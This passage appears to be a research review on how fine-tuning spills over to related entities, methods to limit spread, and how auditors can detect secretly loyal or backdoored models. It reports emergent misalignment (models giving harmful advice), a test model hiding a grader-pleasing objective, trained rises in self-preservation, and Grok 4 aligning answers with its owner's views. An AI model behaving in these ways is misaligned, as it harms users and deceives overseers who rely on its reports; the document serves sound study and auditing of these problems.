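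If chance in pre-training can change the map this much, two similar models might spread the effects of the same fine-tuning quite differently. Large models may vary less. Park found that models trained on more kinds of task had more similar maps, and web text is much more varied than seven geometric problems. RippleBench found that the damage from unlearning faded in much the same way in four families of base model.

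### Why spread still fades with distance

Awasthi and colleagues report that distance between inputs does not predict spillover, while in cds-jb's ladders and RippleBench, effects were weaker on more distant topics. These findings may not conflict, because the studies measure distance between different things.

In the theorem's experiments, distance is the straight-line distance between lists of numbers. The two groups of inputs had the same centre, but one was more spread out. The spread-out inputs were farther from the training examples on average, yet spillover onto them was greater. The linear example shows how this can happen. A company with the vector (8, 6) is 9.2 away from the target (1, 0), while the stranger is 1.4 away. Raising the target's score by 1 raises that company's score by 8 and leaves the stranger's unchanged. The change depends on the dot product with the target, which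 is large for (8, 6) because it is a long vector pointing in much the same direction as the target.

The ladders and RippleBench instead estimate how closely two topics are related in meaning. Related entities appear near similar words, so pre-training gives them similar vectors, and their gradients are then likely to overlap. Distance in meaning predicts spread because topics closer in meaning usually have more gradient overlap. The theorem does not rule out distance measures that correlate with overlap.

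The theory predicts that spread will follow overlap even when overlap doesn't match closeness in meaning. CLaRE's clusters, which join facts about hundreds of different subjects, are one example of such a mismatch. Shared question forms are probably another. All of cds-jb's questions about a claim offer the trained answer as an option, so even the most distant topics overlap somewhat with the training. The curve would then fall with distance and level off, as in the last row of the linear example's table, where the neighbour gains 0.9 and the stranger 0.5. On this reading, the Monaco model's curve levels off near zero and the Amazon model's near 0.7. If so, leaving "Africa" out of the options should reduce the Amazon model's error much more on distant topics than on other rivers.

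## How well the spread can be predicted and limited

Gradient overlap roughly predicts which facts an edit will disturb. Before training, though, a developer usually wants to know more broadly which other behaviours will change, in which direction and by how much. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting this for traits such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, but not for attitudes to companies or countries.

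### Predicting changes in other traits

Hunter and colleagues tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in four ways. They asked for the trait in a system prompt, put eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuned on 50 example answers, or used reinforcement learning with a judge model's score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method suited every model. After each run they scored all the traits again. The spillover from a trained trait A to another trait B is

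$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{after eliciting } A) - z_B(\text{before})$$

where $z_B$ is the average score for trait B, converted to log-odds and standardised. This measure includes drift.

The table shows how well different methods predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. A rank correlation of 1 means a method put all the effects in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one.

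| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for trait A | 0.58 |
| Drift (the average effect on B of training other traits) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning of trait A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
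| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

Running the same training on another model gave the best predictions of the spread. This result may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because two of the three models are versions of the same one. The models may also drift in similar ways, which would raise the correlation without any link between particular traits. Drift alone is a very good predictor. Assuming that the training will have the same side effects as any other training, whatever its subject, works as well as testing a system prompt.

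Much of the drift in Qwen3.5-9B was a return toward its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. If attitudes to countries behave the same way, fine-tuning a chat model on cookery could weaken a national leaning that post-training had produced, though nobody seems to have tested this.

When Claude predicted the effects, it could read the definitions and test questions for every trait but saw no results. Telling it to assume a particular theory, such as that training changes the model's character, did not clearly improve its predictions. Some effects are hard to guess. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84 on the standardised scale) and more punitive (by 0.62), whereas the correlations found in people predicted the opposite. Training a model to claim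 that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

The side effects were usually much smaller than the intended effect. In the median run, the average change in the other traits was 0.27 times the change in the trained trait. This ratio ignores the direction of each change, so drift and random variation both increase it. Runs with stronger training effects also tended to have larger side effects.

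The ratio is a poor estimate for closely related entities. Hunter and colleagues removed or rewrote questions whose answers revealed several traits at once, so most of their traits are probably less alike than two lagers or two furniture companies. The method transfers more easily than the numbers. Before correcting a fact about one company, a developer could train a cheaper model on the same documents and ask it about related companies. A few runs that correct unrelated facts would give an estimate of drift.

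### Emergent misalignment and the cost of staying narrow

The best-studied case of over-broad learning is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject a model was trained on. CrowdStrike suspected this in DeepSeek-R1. In the first experiments, a coding model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to 6 per cent of general questions, such as telling users to hurt themselves. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a much stronger effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the trained models' answers were harmful, and nearly all their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in all nine models tested, which had 0.5 to 32 billion weights. After training on extreme sports advice, 90 per cent of the harmful answers had nothing to do with sport.

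A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice can become harmful in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises an explanation by Soligo and colleagues. Becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change of weights than becoming harmful in one field, and the general solution is also more stable. A penalty during training can keep the behaviour narrow, but a little further training without the penalty makes it general again. The larger change needed for narrow harm matches the linear example, where holding the neighbour fixed also took a larger change of weights.

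In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a narrow solution, but found no strong run whose model fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. This suggests that the original model largely determines where the harm will appear.

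The disagreement about emergent misalignment is mostly about how far it spreads. A commenter on Ed and Anna's post pointed out that medical advice and the general test questions are both forms of advice, and that the effect was much weaker when models were trained on code and tested on advice. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), why narrow training generalises so broadly is an open question. Even so, the spread of harmful advice from medicine to other everyday questions is already broader than the training data required.

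### Contrast examples

The most direct way to limit spread is to add *contrast examples* to the training data, which show the model behaving normally toward entities closely related to the target. A model that extends the new behaviour to those entities then fits the training data badly.

For single facts, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, add one neighbour to each edit. When the edit says that Honda makes the iPad, the search for a new internal vector also rewards the model for saying that Apple makes the iPhone 11. Leaving out a term that keeps the subject's general meaning, the search minimises

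$$-\ln P(\text{Honda} \mid \text{iPad}) - \ln P(\text{Apple} \mid \text{iPhone 11})$$

Including some neighbours in the training data reduced unwanted changes to other neighbours by up to 6 percentage points. In one test on GPT-2 XL, however, the share of rephrased questions that got the new answer fell from 38 to 36 per cent. Baghel and colleagues took the idea from *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), which argues that ordinary fine-tuning can compete with specialised editing methods if the training data include such neighbours.

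Safety training has a similar problem. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones with similar wording. Training examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests reduce this most. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless requests written around phrases from harmful ones limited unnecessary refusals better than about 22,000 general instructions did. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding harmless counterparts of harmful requests to the training data cut refusals of new harmless requests from 33 to 4 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 92 to 88 per cent.

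The nearest neighbours can be the hardest to protect, as in the linear example. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to choose a colour based on a trigger word and a point's position. They then trained it to swap two of the colours, but only for words for positive emotions. Accuracy on the original rule fell to zero for every other category of words, including animals, foods and random strings. Adding a single random string to the training data restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Words for negative emotions, the category closest to the trained one, recovered most slowly, even with more examples, and protecting them rarely helped other categories.

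Contrast examples can also teach the wrong boundary. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but that much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Similarly, if the documents about a corrected company are all long articles and those about its competitors are all short notes, a model may learn to tell them apart by length.

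Ordinary examples from many fields can serve the same purpose when nobody knows where the behaviour will spread. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, and tested several protections. The narrow harmful behaviour stands in for something a developer wants in one field only, so a good method lowers the first figure in this table and preserves the second. The figures are averages over the four fields.

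| Protection during training | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% ordinary examples, specially selected | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Adding an "evil" vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Prompt telling the model to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% |

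Kaczér and colleagues selected examples whose answers an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, then removed refusals. This worked even for insecure code when the misaligned models came from the other three fields. The main weakness was that about 13 per cent of the answers to general questions were still incoherent, compared with 18 per cent without protection and 1 per cent with the penalty.

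Azarbal and colleagues mixed about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into bad medical advice, and general behaviour did not improve. Kaczér and colleagues had more encouraging results with a similar number (270, or 5 per cent of their 5,400 training examples), so the amount can't explain the difference. Variety may explain it, because Azarbal and colleagues had better results with a more diverse set. They also used a stricter test, counting any answer below 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only coherent answers below 30. A method that removed the worst answers but left many mediocre ones could therefore look effective on the second test but not the first.

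None of these studies measured whether contrast examples keep an attitude or false claim about one company from spreading to its competitors. The Finnish IKEA model would be convenient for testing this, because cds-jb trained it without contrast examples. A second version could add training documents that give other companies' correct home countries, and testers could then ask about companies that appear in neither set of documents.

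### A penalty for departing from the original model

Another method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's predictions differ from the original's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty acts on the model's outputs, not its weights. Awasthi and colleagues showed that limiting how far the weights can move can't prevent spillover by itself.

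The penalty's effect depends on which examples the developer applies it to. Kaczér and colleagues measured the divergence on the training examples, so the penalty directly opposed what the model was being trained to do. This probably explains why it nearly halved the harmful behaviour in the trained field. Azarbal and colleagues measured the divergence on separate examples of good behaviour, and the penalty protected the model better than training on those examples did. This is possibly because a training example supplies only one correct next token at each step, while the penalty uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token.

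The penalty can prevent a model from learning something new. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which symbols such as plus and minus swap meanings. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the swapped versions, but with the penalty it stayed at 0 or 1 per cent. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the model also couldn't answer at first. The problem may therefore be limited to tasks that contradict what the model already knows, such as correcting a well-known fact.

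Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inoculation Adapters* that a penalty on unrelated data restricts all generalisation, good or bad. They used nine set-ups in which the training data show one trait that should spread and one that shouldn't. In one, a model trained on dangerous sports advice in French should afterwards speak French without being harmful. On average, the penalty did worst of the methods they compared. The objection also applies to facts. If a model is taught that a company has moved its headquarters, its answers about the company's local taxes should change too, and a penalty that covers those answers would suppress that change.

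### Removing or supplying a concept during training

A more selective method is to remove an unwanted concept from the model's internal activity while it trains. As Riché and colleagues describe it, *concept ablation fine-tuning* finds the directions that represent the concept and projects them out:

$$h' = h - VV^{T}h$$

Here $h$ is an internal vector, and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that represent the concept. The developer removes these directions only during training, so that training cannot lower its loss by strengthening them. On average over the nine set-ups, this method was worse than the best alternatives at balancing keeping the wanted trait against suppressing the unwanted one.

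For facts about entities, the wanted and unwanted changes may use the same directions. To learn that a brewery has moved to Belgium, for example, a model has to use its representation of Belgium, so removing that representation would block the correction as well as the spread. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a gentler form of removal that finds the direction without labels and changes the weight updates, leaving the concept available to the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead penalises movement along internal features that rise or fall as a model becomes misaligned.

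Developers can also stop a model from learning an unwanted trait by using a training prompt that tells it to show the trait, then removing the instruction after training. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced this method, called *inoculation prompting*, in separate 2025 papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The instruction already makes the model more likely to give the unwanted answers, so training has less to change. On the inferred-speaker account, a harmful answer is weak evidence of a malicious character if the prompt asked for it.

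In a small test by Wichers and colleagues, training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, a method called inoculation prompting, the model still learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. Riché and colleagues cite a larger case in which the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning on production tasks. In the table above, more than half of the general harm remained after the method was used, though Kaczér and colleagues report better results with a larger model.

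Inoculation, which means training with a prompt that describes the unwanted trait, often leaves the model able to show that trait under other prompts. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious. It behaved well under a normal prompt, but it gave harmful answers again when told "You are evil" and, to some degree, when told "You write secure code". Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt that denied the trait could trigger it. Inoculation therefore made the behaviour depend on the prompt, so a test with only ordinary prompts could miss it.

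Two variants instead supply the trait inside the model. Kaczér and colleagues added a vector for "evil" to the model's activity during training, which almost eliminated general harm in the table. But in a test with reinforcement learning on maths problems, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, while training with the vector left it at 66 or lowered it to 38, depending on the vector's strength. Riché and colleagues put the unwanted trait in a separate LoRA adapter, which they froze during the main training and then discarded. The simplest version suppressed the trait strongly, and they found no new triggers, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Their confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better the adapters are overall.

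### Edits that protect neighbouring facts

Knowledge editors can build protection into the change of weights. AlphaEdit collects the keys of a large sample of facts to preserve, $K_0$, and allows only changes that have no effect on them:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Delta P, \qquad P K_0 = 0$$

The matrix $P$ removes every part of the change that would alter the output for a key in the sample. In the linear example, this corresponds to holding the neighbour fixed.

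In principle, AlphaEdit protects the preserved facts however large the edit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and found that neighbouring facts still changed. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new fact in 99 per cent of cases, but its score on neighbouring facts had fallen from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent. GPT-J's score fell less, from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

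The guarantee covers only the sample, which may not include a particular neighbour. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a finite sample only approximates the directions that are safe to change. The damage from an edit can also depend on which sample is used. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with its usual sample of Wikipedia text reduced Qwen3's scores in maths and programming almost to zero, while a different reference text kept them near their original level. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were stable with either. Protecting more facts isn't a complete solution, because each independent key in the sample leaves fewer directions for the edit.

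Huang and colleagues plan each edit together with its neighbourhood of related facts. Their method lists the facts that should change and those that shouldn't, and restrains a change more strongly if its key lies close to that of a protected fact. If the planned changes don't produce the wanted answers, the method doesn't make the edit. On RippleEdits, it improved both the spread of wanted changes and the preservation of other facts by at least 7 per cent. However, the developer has to construct the neighbourhood first, and some requested corrections aren't made.

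### Why a sharp boundary needs an explanation

Training a model only on a target entity tends to affect its treatment of close neighbours, and most ways of preventing this require extra data or an extra constraint. A disposition that stops exactly at one entity therefore needs an explanation beyond the training texts about that entity. For example, it would be surprising if a model strongly favoured or distrusted one company but treated its closest competitors just as the original model did. A gradual decline across less related entities needs no such explanation, since the Monaco model almost never answered "Spain" for distant places even though it had no contrast examples.

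Contrast examples are one explanation, but the developer need not have written them for that purpose. Ordinary training data may contain many neutral answers about the competitors and few about the target. The target may also be unusually isolated in the model's internal representations, like the cities that never appeared together with the others in the training data for Yang and Park's models.

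The boundary of the spread may have little to do with entities. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, each with accidental patterns of wording and format. Models learn these patterns and may reject a true fact because of how the question is phrased. If most training questions about one company came from one such set, the model could appear to treat that company differently when it was responding to the format. Testers can check this by asking about the company and its competitors in several formats, including some that don't resemble the training questions about either.

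## From a bias an auditor finds to what the developer intended

Suppose an auditor finds that a model favours one company, B, over its competitors. The developer may have intended this without disclosing it. In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a *secret loyalty* if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or a powerful individual.

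Tests measure what a model does, so they can't establish the intentional part of this definition. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, has a definition closer to what tests can measure. It defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. If training about a sister company, A, accidentally made the model favour B, the model could meet the position paper's definition but not Forethought's.

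Even the behavioural part needs a baseline. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that auditors should compare a model's unequal treatment of one entity with how much its treatment normally varies between entities.

### A worked example

The auditor considers three explanations. The developer trained the model on texts favourable to B, or on texts favourable to A, or did neither. Each explanation has a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before any test, and a likelihood, which is how probable the test result would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

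$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\,P(E \mid H')}$$

Here $H$ is an explanation and $E$ is the evidence. The priors and likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a bias toward B | Probability after finding it | Likelihood of a stronger bias toward A | Probability after both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training about B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
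| Training about A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| No targeting | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

For training about B, the first step multiplies 0.1 by 0.8 to give 0.08. The other two explanations each give 0.04, so training about B accounts for half the total. The auditor then tests A and finds that the model favours it even more. This result would be surprising if the training texts had been about B, and it makes training about A four times as likely as either alternative.

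The 0.4 in the table accounts for spillover. An auditor who didn't know about spillover would expect training about A to have the same effect on B as no targeting, and would use 0.05 instead of 0.4. After the first finding, that auditor would put the probability of training about B at 0.64 instead of 0.50.

The 0.05 chance that an untargeted model favours B may be too low, since Elbouanani and colleagues found consistent leanings for and against particular countries in models that nobody is known to have trained for that purpose. If it were 0.2, the first finding would leave no targeting as the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.57, and the probability of training about B would fall to 0.29.

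Kwon notes that the list of plausible principals is long but finite, so an auditor could in principle test them all. But if the auditor tests 40 companies with a false-positive rate of 0.05, about two will stand out by chance. Each company's prior is also lower, since a 0.1 chance that the developer targeted one of the 40, split evenly, is only 0.0025 for each. With the same likelihoods as in the table, a bias toward B would then put the probability of training about B at about 0.04.

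The list of explanations may also be incomplete. The developer might have trained the model on texts about both companies, or about their whole industry, in which case a stronger bias toward A would be little evidence of whether B was a target.

The three explanations concern the subject of the training texts. A developer may train on favourable texts about a company without wanting a biased model, either to correct an error or because it is using a customer's own documents. Suppose that six in ten developers who train on such texts want the bias. After both findings, the probability that this developer intended to favour B is 0.17 × 0.6, or about 0.10, and the probability that it intended to favour A is about 0.40.

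### Comparing the company with its neighbours

Matched controls are the easiest way to improve on the first finding. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a test of whether models favour their own makers. The researchers asked models for the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The prompt included a social media post that tagged an AI company, and the researchers varied the company. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic, than when it tagged other companies. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 per cent lower when the post tagged Google.

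The results for Claude and Gemini suggest that differences of a few per cent can arise without anybody wanting them. An auditor who saw only the result for Claude might suspect Anthropic of training for it, but the effect for Gemini is similar in size and in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain by a developer's self-interest.

Telling a model which model it is can also bias it toward that model's maker, even without training about the maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models which model they were and then measured their preferences between AI companies. The models strongly preferred the company that matched their assigned identity. They also favored a company called Ramp AI when told they were its model, Kingo, though the researchers had invented both. No training text could have praised Ramp AI, so the preference must have come from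 the assigned identity.

If B is the developer, the probability of finding a bias even without targeted training about B is far above 0.05. The auditor can repeat the test with a different identity in the system prompt. If the bias moves to the new identity's maker, targeted training about B is a poor explanation. If it stays with B, the result is harder to interpret, because the new identity may have had no effect on the model, or the model's training data may have included a lot of web text praising B.

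The choice of controls can also mislead an auditor. In the same study, the models rated Google's chief executive most positively, then OpenAI's, then Anthropic's, and the researchers suggest this reflects how well known each one is. Comparing a famous company with an obscure one may therefore measure fame rather than bias. If the only controls are closely related to the target, the bias may spill over to them, so the comparison would understate it.

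### Finding where the effect is largest

Training about one entity usually affects that entity most, so the auditor can look for the entity with the largest effect. In the worked example, the stronger bias toward A was the main reason to suspect B less. But the auditor has to measure the change from the original model, because the final level of bias alone can lead them to the wrong company. Suppose the original model already chose A over competitors in 97 per cent of comparisons and chose B in 50 per cent. Training about B might raise these figures to 98 and 80. The final model would still favour A more, even though the training texts were about B.

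Measuring the change has its own difficulty when the target is already near the top of the scale. Suppose instead that the training was about A and raised the two figures to 99 and 65:

| Company | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 97% | 99% | +2 | +1.12 |
| B | 50% | 65% | +15 | +0.62 |

The effect seems to peak at B when measured in percentage points. In log-odds it peaks at A, but only if the figures are precise. An auditor who samples 100 answers can't reliably tell 97 per cent from 99, and would need a much larger sample or direct access to the model's probabilities.

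The auditor may also not have tested the entity the developer targeted. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a model to favour one politician, without contrast examples, and it also favoured politically similar ones. An auditor who tests some of the related entities but not the target will find the strongest bias towards whichever of them is most similar to the target.

Later training can also change which entity the model favors most. If users complained about the model's praise for A, the developer might have added neutral answers about A to the training data and none about B. The model would then favor B most, even though the only thing the developer deliberately did about bias was try to remove some.

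### Earlier checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saved partway through training. An auditor with a series of checkpoints can find when the bias appeared. If the model began to favour B just after the developer added texts about A, the auditor has far fewer datasets to examine.

Auditing earlier checkpoints may also uncover evidence that the final model lacks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a test model with the hidden objective of pleasing the flawed automated graders that score answers during training. Automated questioning got the model to reveal this objective after the earlier training stages but almost never after the last one, although the model still acted on the objective.

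But knowing when a bias appeared does not show the developer's motive, and may not even identify the cause. One stage of training can combine hundreds of datasets. A bias may also have been present before the test could detect it, as Bladon and Bent accept for the national leanings they found in chat models. And if chat models drift back toward their base models, unrelated training could undo an earlier correction and bring back a bias toward B.

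### Training data and repeated runs

The training data can largely settle whether a bias toward B spilled over from A. If hundreds of texts praise A and none mentions B, spillover is the natural explanation. However, texts that never name B could still favour it, so a search for names is not enough to show that the data are neutral. Training on dates and dishes gave a model a pro-Israel slant without any political text, and the statements about City 50337 never named Paris.

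Praise of B in the data may also be weak evidence of what the developer intended. If B is a well-known company, it appears in many thousands of ordinary web pages, some of them flattering, so an auditor who looks for praise of B will find it whether or not the developer put it there. Records of who added a dataset, when, and for what stated purpose are better evidence. A developer that did not target any entity should have no instruction to favour B, but a developer that wanted to hide a bias would be unlikely to keep such an instruction where an auditor could find it.

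To test the cause directly, the developer returns to the checkpoint from before training on the texts about A, trains once with them and once without, and compares how the two models treat B. If the bias appears only in the model trained with the texts, they caused it. If removing them only halves the bias, something else also contributed.

One pair of runs may not be enough, because results can vary widely even when the data don't, as they did for Yang and Park's small models. Suppose a company's approval score varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that removing the texts about A lowers the average for B by 10 points. With three runs of each kind, the standard error of that difference is

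$$6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 4.9$$

The 10-point difference is about two standard errors, so even six training runs would leave some doubt. For a large model, probably only the developer could afford them. Runs on a cheaper model are a substitute, but they only show how the texts tend to affect models and can't prove how the texts affected this one.

The run without the texts about A should include a similar amount of neutral training instead. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models mentioned particular entities in their answers. Neutral data changed these rates too, although much less than biased data did. The researchers then treated any change below a set threshold as no change. That is sensible for detecting strong trained preferences, but it could also miss real spillover, which is often small.

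### Tools that read traces of training

The auditor often has neither the training data nor the money for new runs. Several tools are designed to recover the subject of the training from the model itself. Their usefulness for choosing between A and B depends mainly on whether they recover the right name or only the right field.

The best-known tool of this kind uses the activation differences (changes in internal activity) that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports. The researchers translated the differences into words, used them to steer the model's writing, and gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 30 of 33 test models (91 per cent). An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per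 cent, using 50 prompts.

For specific details, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent. A model trained on false facts about cake baking counted as broadly identified if the agent worked out that the training was about baking. By that standard, the answer "beer companies" would count as a success for the Heineken model, even though it would not tell an auditor whether the texts were about Heineken or Carlsberg.

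The traces also depend on how narrow the training was. They became much weaker when the researchers mixed in one ordinary web document for every ten training documents. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left few traces or none. A developer's normal post-training is broad and varied, so finding no trace of B in a commercial model is only weak evidence that nobody targeted B. The tool did work about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model instead of the original chat model, which is useful for open models whose developers publish only the base and final versions.

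LoRAcles are language models that take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about what the adapter learned, without running the fine-tuned model. De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues trained versions for Llama 3.3 70B and for Qwen3-14B, the model in cds-jb's collection, using up to 100,000 adapters as training examples. According to *LoRAcles*, these models do very well on AuditBench, but they are prone to inventing things and currently report only the most prominent changes in behaviour. If the praise for A is the most prominent change, a LoRAcle might not report a weaker, separately trained bias toward B.

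*loracle-olmo3-32b-v3* is a version of the tool that reads adapters for OLMo 3.1 32B. In its model card, ceselder reports that it correctly identified the training topic of adapters it had not seen. For one trained on texts about stone-crushing machinery, it described cone, jaw and impact crushers. But ceselder warns that "specific named entities can drift", so the tool could report B for an adapter trained on A.

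As an invented example, suppose a tool names B 60 per cent of the time when the training was about B, 30 per cent when it was about A, and 5 per cent when there was no targeting. An auditor who has found the bias toward B but has not yet tested A gives these three explanations probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If the tool then names B, the probabilities become 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03. Untargeted training is now very unlikely, but there is still almost a one in five chance that the texts were about A, the sister company.

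Anthropic has developed a related tool, the introspection adapter, which researchers add to a fine-tuned model to make it describe its learned behaviour when asked. The adapter also did very well on AuditBench's 56 models. AuditBench is a good test of whether a tool can find a deliberately trained behaviour, but a poor test of whether it can distinguish the target entity from related entities.

A tool's findings can also depend on the texts the auditor runs it on. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' next-token predictions on a set of reference texts and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours. The researchers tested it on a model that had learned 52 false claims about what automated graders prefer. With Spanish or multilingual texts, the method listed words for colours, which matched a claim that graders reward colour words in Spanish answers. With maths problems, it instead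 listed tokens related to a claim about writing probabilities as odds. For example, an auditor who used only recipes as reference texts could miss a bias toward B that appears only in investment advice.

### A doctor whom nobody meant to teach

A tool can recover the right name and still mislead an auditor about intention. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compared the outputs of original and fine-tuned models without looking at their weights. They had the fine-tuned model continue an empty text or a single word such as "The", and exaggerated its differences from the original at every token:

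$$\text{score} = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \beta \log p_{\text{original}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares the fine-tuned model's probability for a token and divides by the original's. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of the word "Heineken" from 0.001 to 0.03, while "beer" has stayed at 0.2. In ordinary writing "beer" is still nearly seven times as likely. After the adjustment the two words have values of 0.9 and 0.2, so "Heineken" is more than four times as likely. (The method also excludes words that the fine-tuned model finds very improbable, which would otherwise sometimes get high scores.)

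Brzozowski and colleagues tested this on 20 models, made by training four base models on each of five false stories. Graders scored the recovered descriptions from 1 to 5, and a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The new method averaged 4 or more for 16 models. Activation differences averaged 2.42 over all 20 and scored lower than the new method on 18. The new method therefore seems better suited to telling A from B, but it requires the next-token probabilities of both models, which many commercial services don't provide.

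Besides the false stories, the method recovered an invented expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a cake researcher, the chair of a drug-approval committee, a chief technology officer, a political scientist and an expert on ancient concrete. The researchers who designed the false stories had not asked for her. The language model that wrote the training documents, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, had apparently used her repeatedly.

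| False story | Training documents that name her | Recovered texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in software code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| An abortion vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

If Dr Rodriguez had been a real executive, an auditor who found her in five unrelated models might have suspected a campaign to promote her. The auditor would have been right about what the models had learned, but wrong to infer that anyone intended it. A real company could get into a model the same way if the program that writes the training documents keeps using it as an example of a well-run business.

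An auditor can also overestimate a name's importance in the training data by judging it from how often the tool produces it. The woman in the cake story appears in almost half the recovered texts but in only one of every 200 training documents, a nearly hundredfold difference.

Accidents like this can also help an auditor. In six of the 20 cases, the AI agent that summarised the recovered texts concluded that the training data were synthetic or made up, because of inconsistencies such as one author working in incompatible fields. That is evidence about how the developer produced the data. If the same invented expert appeared only in the texts about A, that could also help the auditor connect the bias toward B with those texts.

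### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a commercial model that seemed loyal to one person is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Without mentioning Musk, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it had no personal opinions, then that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched the web for his position and X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

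The behaviour is consistent with xAI having trained the model to follow the views of the company's owner. xAI gave a different explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), that when somebody asks Grok for its opinion, the model reasons that as an AI it has none. But because it can identify itself as Grok 4, built by xAI, it "searches to see what xAI or Elon Musk might have said" and aligns itself with the company.

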